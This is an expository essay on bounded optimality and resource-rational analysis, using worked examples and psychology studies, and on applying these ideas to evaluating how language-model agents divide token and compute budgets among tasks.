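Metalevel rationality requires an agent to choose what to think about, and that choice also takes thought. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) found that, for a common type of planning problem, the best method of controlling a polynomial-time planner also runs in polynomial time but takes appreciably more work than the planning. The agent then has to decide how much time to spend on control, and this problem repeats at every level without end. Das (2006) writes in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* that researchers who account for the computation used in thinking almost always ignore this regress and stop at the first level. Chess programs do well with rough controls, such as a limit on how many moves they look ahead, but there is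 no reason to think these are the best possible.

### The definition

Let f be a policy, whose action at any moment may be "do nothing yet". Let **E** be a set of environments with a probability for each, and V(f, **E**) the policy's expected utility across them. The perfectly rational policy is

f_opt = argmax over all policies f of V(f, **E**),

where "argmax" means whichever choice gives the highest value. This formula does not mention a computer. Russell and Subramanian add a machine M and the set of all programs that M can run. Each program l produces some policy when it runs on M, and V(l, M, **E**) is the expected utility of that policy. A bounded-optimal agent runs

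l_opt = argmax over all programs l that M can run of V(l, M, **E**).

A policy is *feasible* on M if some program on M produces it. Feasibility is stricter than computability because the program must produce each action at the right moment, and f_opt is usually not feasible. But l_opt always exists on M. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs, as Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence*, so at least one of them must have the highest score. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one of these would get the best expected result against the grandmasters.

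The best program doesn't have to calculate utilities or weigh the time and computation that thinking takes. A chess program that plays its first ten moves from a stored table could be bounded-optimal. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) apply the definition to human psychology in *Computational Rationality* and leave the optimising to the theorist who analyses the agent. An evaluator therefore doesn't need to look for weighing of time and computation in the text a language model writes while working.

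Russell concludes that the concept of rational action makes no sense for an agent with limited computation, and that one can only ask which program does best on average. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) is less strict. It builds on Herbert Simon's *satisficing*, which means searching until a solution is good enough, and suggests that an agent behaves correctly if its decisions are reasonable given its information, time and resources. An evaluator could then judge individual decisions, but someone has to define what counts as reasonable. Das similarly objects that satisficing does not specify how good a satisfactory outcome has to be.

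### Three rules and an unknown deadline

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with an agent that has three decision rules. Each takes a fixed time and recommends an action with a known expected reward, which they call the rule's quality:

| Rule | Quality | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 0.7 | 7 seconds |

The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment from 0 to 10 seconds, and the agent doesn't know when until it arrives. A program is a list of rules to run in order. When the deadline arrives or the list ends, the agent follows the best rule that has finished. If none has finished, the agent gets nothing.

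Rule 3 has the highest quality, but it finishes in time only if the deadline falls after 7 seconds. The chance of that is 0.3, so rule 3 alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A program that runs rule 1 and then rule 2 has a recommendation worth 0.2 after 2 seconds and one worth 0.5 after 7 seconds, so this program is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| Program | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 alone | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
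| Rule 2 alone | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Rule 3 alone | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 1, then 2 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1, then 3 | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 2, then 3 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1, then 2, then 3 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |

No program on this machine can score more than 0.25, so the four programs in the table that reach 0.25 are bounded-optimal. An agent that needed no time to think could follow rule 3's recommendation immediately and score 0.7. An evaluator who used that agent as the reference point would give the best possible program on this machine 36% (0.25/0.7).

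The example also shows why the standard applies to programs and not to single decisions. Suppose the agent runs only rule 2. Rule 1 would earn more if the deadline fell between 2 and 5 seconds, and rule 3 would earn more if it fell after 7 seconds. Together these make up 60% of cases, yet no program has a higher average. An evaluator who looked at only one case could easily mistake a bounded-optimal agent for a poor one, even if they knew the deadline.

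### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian then simulated a machine that sorts letters into bins by reading their postcodes. They gave it 40 neural networks with run times from 1 to 40 seconds. A network that runs for t seconds reads the postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 83% for 2 seconds and 99% for 5. If no network has finished when the next letter arrives, the current letter goes to a reject bin.

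They compared four kinds of program:

- the bounded-optimal sequence of networks
- the best single network
- the network whose run time equals the average gap between letters, labelled the 50% rule
- the network that finishes in time for 90% of letters

The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate the sequence did about 7% better, with no extra computing power. At slower rates it did better because it rejected fewer letters, since a quick network at the start usually has an answer ready if the next letter comes early. When Russell and Subramanian made the gaps between letters more variable but kept the average at 20 seconds, the sequence's performance hardly changed, and its lead over the best single network grew.

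The simpler rules of thumb worked only at some arrival rates. The 50% rule matched the best single network when the average gap between letters was 2 seconds or less, but fell far behind when it was more than 5 seconds. The 90% rule did poorly at gaps of up to 3 seconds and caught up at gaps longer than 4 seconds.

The sequence is optimal only among programs that run these networks in a fixed order. A program that first checked each letter and chose a short network for clear handwriting might do better, but this machine cannot run it. So to specify a machine, an evaluator has to say what kinds of program it can run as well as how fast it is.

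### Who decides what the machine is?

Small changes to the machine can reverse a ranking. In the three-rule example, rule 2 alone beats rule 3 alone by 0.25 to 0.21. The two rules tie on a machine 20% faster, and rule 3 wins by 0.455 to 0.375 on one twice as fast. Limits on computation can also change which kind of behaviour is best. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, constant betrayal is the only equilibrium for players with unlimited computation. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that near-cooperation is also an equilibrium if each player is a simple machine with not too many internal states relative to the number of rounds.

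A chess computer of 1995 was a single device, but a language-model agent may use rented processors, search engines and copies of itself, so evaluators have to define what counts as its machine. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn their abilities into something cheap that runs at scale, gives each agent one NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, 8 processor cores, 10 hours and 5 million tokens (word fragments that the model reads or writes). An agent may call its own model for help, but those calls count against its token budget, and it may not call other models. It can also use the internet freely, which leaves the machine partly undefined, because a solution it downloads may have taken someone else months of computation.

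*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) and *Agent in a Bottle* count tokens differently. Suppose an agent writes 1 million tokens, reads 1 million new ones and rereads 20 million that the system has stored. *When Agents Slow Down* gives each agent 100 million tokens per task and counts every token equally, so the agent has used 22 million, about a fifth of its budget. *Agent in a Bottle* counts a written token as two new input tokens and a stored token as a tenth of one. Measured in new input tokens, the total is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 million, which is the whole budget in *Agent in a Bottle*.

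The size of the budget can matter a lot. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. However, they used only twelve of the problems, and the gain varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

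Results also depend on how the agent is allowed to spend its budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, one attempt with 5 million tokens succeeded 41.7% of the time. When the same budget was split evenly across ten separate attempts, at least one was correct 60.6% of the time. Splitting the budget is useful only if something can pick out the correct answer. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse when McFadyen and colleagues split the budget. They recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets, which amounts to scoring the agent on many machines instead of one.

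Anyone applying this standard must also decide where the machine ends and the program begins. If the machine is a set of processors, the model's billions of learned numbers are part of the program, and l_opt may be a model that nobody has trained. If the machine includes the model, the program is only the *harness*, the surrounding software that controls what the model reads, stores and checks. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Its "Language Model Agent Machine" keeps the model fixed and counts model calls, the text passed to the model, memory transfers, tool use and checks. The harness may copy and store information relevant to the task but can create it only by calling the model or a tool, so a designer cannot hide the answer in the harness.

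Two harnesses running the same model can use very different amounts of computation. In a chain of 100 steps that each produce 1,000 symbols, a harness that passes on only the latest result sends the model about 100,000 symbols in total, while one that repeats the whole history each time sends about 5 million. But when Zhao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chains of mathematics problems, putting a whole chain into a single call greatly reduced the input but made the answers less reliable.

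The definition can still apply to an agent that can buy computing power. Suppose the agent starts with a laptop and $100, and can rent a processor for $2 an hour. The evaluator can treat the laptop as the machine, the rental market as part of the environment and renting as an action. The bounded-optimal program then includes the best plan for renting. But that program may change if the price rises to $3. And if the agent can earn money to rent more processors, the laptop limits it less and less. The evaluator can instead subtract the price of computation from the agent's score, as resource-rational analysis does.

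### Limits that an agent chooses

*Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* (Musslick and Masís, 2023) argues that some limits result from choices. People can't follow two conversations at once, even though the brain has billions of neurons working in parallel. One explanation is that both conversations need the same representation of language. Separate representations would let a person follow both, but sharing one makes learning faster, and people need to learn a language more often than they need to listen to two speakers. On this view, the limit results from a good trade-off between learning speed and multitasking and isn't fixed by the hardware.

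Agents can also change their limits by learning. Musslick and Masís write this as

B(t+1) = L(c(t), B(t), E),

where B(t) is the agent's limits at time t, c(t) is the mental operations it carries out, E is its set of environments and L describes how those operations change the limits. Someone who practises the piano gives up time now to be able to do more later. Rats do something similar, giving up immediate rewards to learn faster.

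Suppose a software agent can complete 10 tasks an hour, or spend two hours building a tool that then lets it complete 20 an hour. Over a ten-hour day, it would complete 160 tasks if it built the tool and 100 if it didn't. After three hours, though, it would have completed only 20 tasks with the tool, compared with 30 without it, and the totals would not be equal until the fourth hour ended. An evaluator who treated the agent's abilities as fixed from the start and stopped the test at three hours would prefer the agent that did not build the tool.

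This objection does not defeat the definition if the evaluator judges the whole period. Lewis and colleagues point out that a policy can depend on everything the agent has observed, so a single policy can include any amount of learning. The evaluator can keep the starting machine fixed and treat practice and tool-building as part of what the program does. But the evaluator must then choose the period's length, and the best program may depend on that choice. Russell and Subramanian expected learning to cause difficulties. They wrote that if the program is too small, there may be no stable best configuration, and the agent may have to keep rewriting itself as it becomes obsolete.

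### Who decides which situations count?

The definition averages over a set of environments, and Das notes that it is not obvious where this set should come from. Das's answer is to use the problems the agent would meet if deployed. This works reasonably well for a mail sorter, whose owner can record when letters arrive, but it is harder for a general assistant, whose users may bring it new kinds of work once they find out what it can do.

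Das adds that a general agent may be bounded-optimal overall without being bounded-optimal for any one of its tasks. Suppose the three-rule agent has two equally common jobs, with deadlines of 6 and 8 seconds, and cannot tell them apart. Rule 2 scores 0.5 on both. Rule 3 scores 0.7 on the 8-second job and 0 on the 6-second job, an average of 0.35. Rule 2 is the best choice overall, but an evaluator who tested only the 8-second job would find that it scored 0.2 below the best program for that job.

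The same problem arises when an agent has adapted to one environment and an evaluator tests it in another. Lewis and colleagues give the example of human forgetting. John Anderson and Lael Schooler argued that forgetting is optimal because people become less likely to need a piece of information over time. The same memory would look faulty in a laboratory test with equal numbers of questions about old and new facts. Lewis and colleagues therefore distinguish the environment that shaped an agent from the one in which a researcher observes it. To find out whether an agent suits a particular job, an evaluator should test it in the environment of that job, regardless of what its developer designed it for. If the agent does badly, the distinction helps the evaluator tell whether the program is poor or is a good one built for a different environment.

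### Looking for the best program

Even if everyone agrees on the machine and the environments, the evaluator still has to find l_opt, or at least its score. With a finite set of tests that each end after a fixed time, a computer could in principle run every possible program and keep the best. The problem is therefore computable, but it is intractable when the number of programs has 20 million digits.

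Das therefore argues that bounded optimality only moves the burden of being rational from the agent to its designer. Das still thinks this is an improvement, since the designer has to solve the problem once, while a perfectly rational agent would have to solve a hard problem at every decision. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar argument about human minds. Some theories explain how people think efficiently by assuming that evolution gave them suitable mental machinery. Rich and colleagues reply that finding such machinery is itself intractable, so these theories only move the problem from the mind to evolution. An evaluator who needs l_opt as a reference point faces the same problem as the designer.

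For a small enough class of programs, the problem can be easy. Russell and Subramanian prove that at least one best sequence runs its rules in order of increasing quality. With 40 networks, that leaves about 1.1 trillion sequences, but their method finds the best one in on the order of 1.3 million steps by building it up from shorter sequences. They also show that when the agent has to learn its rules from experience, the resulting program is within 0.04 of l_opt if each learned rule is within 0.02 of the best possible rule with the same run time and the estimates of quality are within 0.01. These results depend on the simple machine, and they expected strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve with richer classes of programs. They also proposed a looser, asymptotic version, which allows a program some constant factor of extra speed or memory.

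For harder problems, Das recommends using the best program that anyone has found so far. To identify it, Das asks which algorithm we would choose if we had to hand control of our own behaviour in that area to an artificial agent. This gives the evaluator something to measure, but the score's reference point now depends on how hard people have looked, and it moves whenever somebody finds a better program.

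The score of the best known program is also a lower limit on the score of l_opt, provided the program runs on the same machine. The score of a perfectly rational agent is an upper limit, and an evaluator can sometimes bound that score without knowing how to achieve it, as with Max-Cut. Suppose an evaluator of the three-rule agent had tried only rules 1 and 3, each on its own. The evaluator would know that the best program scores between 0.21 and 0.7. An agent that then scored 0.25 would beat the best known score by 19%. It would also be bounded-optimal, but the evaluator could not know that without a proof that no program on the machine scores higher.

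## Resource-rational analysis: counting the cost of thinking

An evaluator who subtracts a penalty for computation from an agent's score doesn't have to fix a budget in advance. An agent that thinks for longer can still score higher if its better decisions add more to the score than the extra computation subtracts. Psychologists have worked this idea out in detail to explain how people think. *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman, 2015) set out a method called *resource-rational analysis*. A way of deciding is *resource-rational* if it gives the highest expected benefit after subtracting a penalty for the computation it uses. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) developed the method further and was published with commentaries, several of them critical.

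### From a problem to an algorithm

Lieder and Griffiths describe five steps:

1. State the problem that a mental process solves, and its ideal solution.
2. Assume a set of basic operations that the mind can carry out, such as recalling one memory, and a cost for each.
3. Find the algorithm, built from these operations, that has the best trade-off between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare the algorithm's predictions with what people do.
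5. Where the predictions fail, revise the problem or the assumed operations and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic.

The third step uses the formula

h\* = argmax over all h in H of [E(u | h) − E(cost | h)],

where h is a method of deciding, H is the set of methods that the brain can carry out, and u is the utility of the resulting decision. The cost is an *opportunity cost*, meaning what the same time and mental resources could have earned elsewhere. If a method occupies two units of memory for three seconds, and a unit of memory could earn 0.01 a second on other tasks, the method costs 0.06.

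Lieder and Griffiths start from bounded optimality, which does not subtract a cost for thinking. They define the best mind as the one with the highest expected utility over a whole life. A slow mind does badly by this standard because the world changes while it thinks. To study one decision at a time, they divide the life into episodes. Time spent on one episode is lost to the others, and the cost term in resource-rational analysis represents that loss.

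Griffiths and colleagues also apply the subtraction to a single calculation. The *value of computation* of a calculation c is

VOC(c) = E[max over a of E(Q(s, a) | B)] − cost(c),

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward for taking action a in situation s, and B is what the agent believes after the calculation. The agent doesn't know in advance what it will come to believe, so the outer expectation averages over the possible results.

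Suppose a contractor can take a job worth $100 or a second job that is equally likely to be worth $160 or $20. Without more information, the first job is better, because the second is worth $90 on average. A calculation that costs $10 would show what the second job is worth. The contractor would then take the second job half the time, for $160, and the first job otherwise, for $100. That averages $130, or $120 after paying for the calculation, which is $20 more than the contractor gets by choosing at once. If the first job paid $170, no result could change the choice, and the calculation would waste $10.

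### One sample or five

In *One and Done*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) used this kind of reasoning to ask how long an agent should think before choosing between two options. Their agent can't calculate probabilities directly, but it can imagine possible outcomes, and more likely outcomes come to mind more often. Each imagined outcome is a *sample*. For example, a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel might picture the traffic and note which route is faster. The agent draws k samples and picks the option that does better in most of them.

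Suppose the bridge is faster with probability p = 0.7. If q is the probability that most of the samples favour the bridge, the agent chooses correctly with probability

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

With one sample, q is 0.7, and the agent is right 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of the time. With three samples, q rises to 0.784 and accuracy to 61.4%. Even an agent that knew the exact probability would be right only 70% of the time, because the tunnel is sometimes faster. If a right choice is worth 1 and each sample costs 0.02, the scores are:

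| Samples | Right choices | Cost | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50.0% | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 58.0% | 0.02 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 0.06 | 0.554 |
| 5 | 63.5% | 0.10 | 0.535 |

One sample is best, although an evaluator who counted only right choices would rank the five-sample agent first. The best number of samples depends on the penalty per sample and the value of a right choice. With a penalty of 0.01, five samples would narrowly beat three. If the penalty stays at 0.02 but a right choice is worth 10, the agent should draw 15 samples, for a net score of 6.50 compared with 5.78 for one sample.

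Vul and colleagues count the time each sample takes and look for the number of samples per choice that earns the most money per second. Suppose an agent has 100 seconds, each action takes one second, and each right choice pays $1. If the agent always guesses, and a guess is right half the time, it makes 100 choices and expects to earn $50. If it draws one sample before each choice, and a sample also takes a second, it makes only 50 choices and would have to get every one right to earn $50, so it should guess.

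They also consider an agent that doesn't know how predictable the world is, with p equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1. The first sample raises its accuracy from 50% to 67%, and unlimited samples would raise it only to 75%. If a wrong choice loses as much as a right one earns, one sample is best whenever an action takes less than about ten times as long as a sample. Letting the agent stop as soon as its samples clearly favour one option leaves the expected number of samples nearly the same.

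This result helps explain why, in many experiments, each person's answers look like the product of one or a few samples, even though the group's average answer matches the ideal calculation. Vul and colleagues show that an agent that reasons with probabilities might use just as few samples if sampling takes time. Some psychologists had taken the small number of samples as evidence that people don't reason with probabilities.

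Griffiths and colleagues point out that the analysis assumes every sample comes from exactly the right probability distribution, although producing even one such sample can be very hard. An agent that gets perfect samples for 0.02 each is spared most of the difficult computation.

### Anchoring as early stopping

A theorist can replace the perfect sample with a small adjustment to the previous guess, which takes less computation. Griffiths and colleagues report that the best method then often stops after a few adjustments, leaving the estimate too close to where it started. People's estimates show the same bias, which psychologists call *anchoring*. In a 1974 demonstration by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated how many African countries were in the United Nations. Participants who saw higher numbers tended to give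 higher estimates.

If anchoring results from stopping early to save time, people should adjust less when time is penalized and more when errors are penalized. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this with 30 people recruited online, but excluded six who misunderstood the task. Participants predicted when somebody would catch a bus, given the timetable, the time the person reached the stop and ten earlier departure times. Everyone made 20 predictions under each of four scoring rules. A prediction earned up to 100 points, which were worth one cent. The rules combined a time penalty of either zero or 30 points per second with an error penalty of either zero or 10 points per unit of error.

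The researchers then estimated each participant's starting guess and how far the participant moved from it towards the right answer:

| | Errors free | Errors costly |
|---|---|---|
| Time free | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time costly | 19.6% | 42.5% |

Penalizing time reduced the average adjustment from 50.7% to 31.0%, and penalizing errors raised it from 31.6% to 50.1%. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they don't show that people found the best trade-off. When only time was penalized, participants could have earned the most points by clicking anywhere immediately, yet they still moved about a fifth of the way to the right answer. Lieder and colleagues also had to infer the starting guesses from the answers. In a second experiment they supplied the starting numbers, and penalizing time again reduced the adjustment, from 37.2% to 28.2%.

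Later tests with more typical anchoring questions found no such effect. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, ran four studies with 898 participants after publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses. In the largest, 368 people saw a high or low number and then answered questions such as how tall the tallest redwood is. A seven-second limit cut the average response time from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds but did not significantly increase the effect of the high and low numbers on the estimates.

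These participants earned nothing for accuracy, so under the resource-rational account they had little reason to use extra time. Röseler and colleagues add that the bus task differs so much from the usual anchoring tasks that its biases may not be anchoring. The bus experiment is therefore good evidence that people respond to penalties for time and error, but weaker evidence about why anchoring happens elsewhere.

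### From minds to machines

Lieder and Griffiths mostly present their method as a way to discover how the mind works. They also suggest using the best algorithm it identifies as a more realistic standard for judging whether people are rational, but only if researchers have measured people's mental limits independently, which is difficult and seldom done. Where the costs are clear, the standard can give a graded score. In the planning studies they describe, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, although they agreed with the best strategy only about 55% of the time.

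The condition is much easier to meet for machines. A psychologist has to guess from a person's behaviour what each mental operation costs, and adjusts the assumed costs until they explain that behaviour. An evaluator of a language-model agent can read the token count, the bill and the running time from a log, and so can fix the costs before judging the behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths proposed AI benchmarks that limit computation to a biologically plausible level, but the actual prices of computation are more useful to someone choosing an agent for a job.

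Suppose an agent can answer a question quickly for 2 cents and be right 80% of the time, or work longer for 30 cents and be right 90% of the time. If a right answer is worth $1, the quick method has an average net value of 78 cents and the slow one 60 cents. If a right answer is worth $10, the slow method is better, with a net value of $8.70 compared with $7.98. The two methods are equally good when a right answer is worth $2.80. Suppose also that someone who earns $30 an hour has to wait an extra five minutes for the slow answer. The wait costs $2.50, so a right answer has to be worth $27.80 before the slow method is as good as the quick one. If the agent works overnight and nobody waits, that threshold is $2.80 again.

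A log shows how much time and computation an agent used, but somebody still has to decide what a right answer is worth and how much a delay matters. Token prices also differ between providers and change over time, so the ranking of two agents can reverse even if neither behaves differently. Evaluators can publish the results, tokens and running times separately, so that readers can apply their own weights. Or they can give the agent a single budget for several tasks. The cost of using a token on one task is then the value it could have produced on another, as in Lieder and Griffiths's original definition of computational cost.

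An evaluator also has to decide whether to count resources used before the test. The formula above includes the resources people use to carry out a method but not those used to discover it, because Lieder and Griffiths assume that evolution and learning have usually discovered it already. The equivalent for a machine is to count the cost of running a model but not of training it. Suppose a developer spends $1 million training a model to reason more briefly, which saves 5 cents per question. The training pays for itself after 20 million questions. The developer has to count the $1 million, but a customer choosing between two finished models can ignore it.

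Once the evaluator has decided how heavily to penalize computation, ranking two agents doesn't require h\*. In the sampling example, the one-sample agent beats the three-sample agent by 0.560 to 0.554, even if another method would beat both. The evaluator needs h\* only to measure how much an agent could improve.

### Choosing costs to fit the behaviour

Critics worry that a theorist can make any behaviour look optimal by assuming the right costs. In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argue that in the extreme case the theory is empty, because a brain's architecture limits everything the brain does. In another, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object that the article cites limits on time when discussing decisions, limits on memory when discussing memory, and so on, without giving a rule for what counts as a limit.

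In the sampling example, an observer can easily make different numbers of samples look optimal by assuming different costs. Drawing one sample is optimal if each sample costs between about 0.017 and 0.08, guessing without sampling is optimal if the cost is higher, and drawing 15 samples is optimal if it is about 0.002. But no cost above zero makes it optimal to always draw two samples and toss a coin when they disagree, because an agent that does this is right 58% of the time, the same as with one sample. To defend this agent, the observer would have to change some other assumption, such as which operations the agent can carry out.

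Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge the danger. They recommend basing the assumed limits on independent measurements, such as tests of processing speed or memory capacity. If a theorist has to estimate a cost from behaviour, they want to see whether the model predicts other behaviour it wasn't designed to explain. Bates and colleagues would be stricter and limit every kind of thinking only by how much information the mind can store or transmit. Lieder and Griffiths reply that minds also differ in how much computation they can do with the information they have.

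Another commentator, Cvetomir Dimov, explains that good measurements are scarce because even a simple experiment involves several mental processes at once, so its results don't isolate the limits of any one of them. An evaluator with a log of an agent's tokens doesn't have this problem. The objection is therefore much weaker if the evaluator decides how much to penalize the use of tokens and time before seeing the results. It becomes serious again if a developer defends a poor score by saying afterwards that users care more about speed than the evaluator assumed.

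### Failures that no cost explains

Davis and Marcus also argue that many human failures have little to do with saving effort. People drive drunk and die taking selfies, and parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords. People trained in memory techniques can go well beyond ordinary limits, and Davis and Marcus take this as a sign that those limits are not an inevitable result of how the brain works.

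Lieder and Griffiths reply that the theory concerns how well a mental mechanism does on average across all the situations it is adapted to, so a few disasters can't refute it. Memory may also be better suited to the environment people evolved in than to remembering ten-digit numbers. They add that they never claimed people were perfectly resource-rational, and that assuming people are is useful for generating hypotheses.

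This defends the method as psychology, but an evaluator doesn't have to explain an agent's failures or find an environment that would excuse them. Suppose an agent sometimes deletes a file worth $500 because it doesn't reread an instruction, and rereading would cost a tenth of a cent. Rereading is then worthwhile if it prevents more than one deletion in 500,000 jobs. An agent that deletes a file in one job in a thousand is making a serious mistake that the cost of rereading doesn't excuse. But a single deletion wouldn't show how often the agent fails.

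### Deciding how long to think

Resource-rational analysis still faces the regress that affects metalevel rationality, in which deciding how long to think also takes thought. Suppose the sampling agent faces equal numbers of choices worth 1 and choices worth 10, and each sample costs 0.02. If it knows the stakes, it can draw one sample for the small choices and 15 for the large ones, for an average net score of 3.53. If it treats all choices alike, its best option is to draw 11 samples every time, which averages 3.46. Checking the stakes first is therefore worth up to about 0.07 per choice, but deciding whether to check also has a cost.

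The economist John Conlisk discussed this regress in a 1996 survey of research on bounded rationality. When a theorist includes the effort of solving a problem in the problem itself, the result is a larger problem that also takes effort to solve. The economist Barton Lipman had shown in 1991 that, under certain conditions, this endless series of problems can have a consistent solution. His result makes the regress less troubling for a theorist who wants to describe an agent, but it doesn't give the agent a way to decide with little computation.

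Lieder and Griffiths avoid the regress by proposing that people follow a good rule, or heuristic, that evolution, learning and childhood development have usually already found, instead of solving the formula themselves. By contrast, shoppers in George Stigler's 1961 model have to work out how to balance the benefit of checking more prices against the time it takes. The search for a good rule still has to take place somewhere, as Rich and colleagues objected in the case of evolution. Lieder and Griffiths also accept that nobody can have a separate rule for every situation, so people may need "heuristics for choosing heuristics".

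Matteo Colombo, a philosopher who wrote one of the commentaries, asks when a departure from the best method counts as an error. If a good method for choosing rules occasionally leads a person to a poor rule, it isn't obvious that the person has been irrational. An evaluator can leave this question open by counting every token, whatever the agent used it for. If an agent uses 200 tokens to decide how long to think and 800 to think, the evaluator counts all 1,000. Planning raises the agent's net score if it improves the decisions by more than the penalty for those 200 tokens, and otherwise lowers it. The evaluator can therefore score the whole process without a separate standard for how well the agent planned.

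### Finding the best method

Even with agreed costs, the third step of the analysis may be intractable, because the value of each operation depends on the operations that follow it. The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson proposed in 2005 that people simplify the problem by looking only one step ahead and stop when the next operation isn't worth its cost. Lieder and Griffiths report that this model correctly predicted people's suboptimal searches for information in a simple task.

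However, looking one step ahead can fail badly as a way of finding the best method. In the sampling example, a second sample improves accuracy only if the agent also draws a third. An agent that looks only one sample ahead therefore always stops after the first, even when a right choice is worth 10 and drawing 15 samples would raise its net score by 0.72.

Computers can now derive some resource-rational strategies. In one application that Lieder and Griffiths describe, people chose among bets whose payoffs they could uncover one at a time, and a program looked for the best way to do this. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the others, the program found a strategy that psychologists had not described. The strategy is to look only at the payoffs for the most likely outcome and take the first bet that pays enough. A follow-up experiment showed that people use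 this strategy in such cases.

Lieder and Griffiths say researchers have so far applied these methods only to laboratory tasks with a simple and fully known structure. For a language-model agent that writes software, nobody can list all the methods in H, let alone find the best one. An evaluator therefore usually can't tell how far an agent is from the best possible score.

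## Do language models spend computation well?

An evaluator who can't find the best way to use a budget can still check whether a model uses it as well as its own abilities allow. Suppose a model can solve a puzzle in 500 tokens when it sees the puzzle alone. If it later gets the same puzzle in a set of six, uses its whole budget on the other five and leaves that one blank, it probably divided the budget badly. Three studies from 2026 judge how a model divides computation among problems by comparing the results with its performance on each problem alone. A fourth examines how models choose a method within a single problem, and reaches a more favourable conclusion. All four studies used models from mid-2026 or earlier.

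### Six problems and one budget

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models contests of six problems each, with one budget for the whole contest. It had 50 contests in each of three subjects: Olympiad mathematics, competitive programming and abstract puzzles. Each contest had three easy problems, two medium ones and a hard one, but the models weren't told which was which. In one setting the models could only write text, and the budget limited their output tokens. In the other they could also run commands on a computer, and the budget limited the number of commands that did any calculation.

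The researchers first ran each model on the contests without a limit and averaged how much computation it used. They then set its budget at either 20% or 80% of that average.

To get a reference point, Wang and colleagues ran the same model on each problem alone. They used five budget levels, from 5% to 80% of the natural use for a whole contest, and made five attempts at each level to measure the success rate. A computer then picked one level for each problem, or zero, to get the most expected correct answers within the contest's budget. This is a version of the *knapsack problem*, in which the goal is to pack the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited size. Six problems with six options each allow only 46,656 combinations, so the computer could check them all.

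Here is a smaller case, with three problems and a budget of 2,000 tokens:

| Problem | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 60% |

The best choice is to spend 1,000 tokens on A and 500 each on B and C, for 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.8 expected correct answers. Spending everything on A would guarantee one correct answer and no more. If the model averages 1.2 when it divides the budget itself, its *gap ratio* is

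(reference − contest score) / reference = (1.8 − 1.2) / 1.8 = 33%.

A lower ratio is better. The following row of the main results is for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, working without tools on 80% of its natural use:

| | Mathematics | Programming | Abstract puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 76,642 | 67,200 | 62,000 |
| Contest score (out of 6) | 3.94 | 3.06 | 2.90 |
| Reference | 5.08 | 4.62 | 4.64 |
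| Gap ratio | 22.4% | 33.8% | 37.5% |

In programming, for example, the model fell 1.56 answers short of the reference, so the gap ratio was 1.56/4.62, or 33.8%. The full results cover six models, two settings, two budgets and three subjects, for 72 comparisons. The reference beat the model in 71 of them and tied with Claude Opus 4.8 in the other, which was in mathematics with tools and the tighter budget. The highest gap ratio was 82%.

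Ten annotators read the contest records to find out why models missed problems that the reference included. With the tighter budget, four of the six models most often missed these problems because they had used the budget on other problems. With the looser budget, four models most often missed them because they had started a problem and stopped before answering. In one programming contest, another DeepSeek model used all ten of its actions on a problem from the easy group, which it failed to solve. It never opened the other five problems, although it had solved four of them in two actions each when given each problem alone.

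The longer prompt seems to explain little of this. When Wang and colleagues showed two models all six problems but asked for an answer to only one, accuracy averaged 1.1 percentage points lower than when the models saw that problem alone.

Wang and colleagues also compared the models with an equal split of the budget. In the setting without tools and with the looser budget, the equal split beat at least three of the six models. The abstract says three, but the results section names four (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8), and the scores appear only in a chart.

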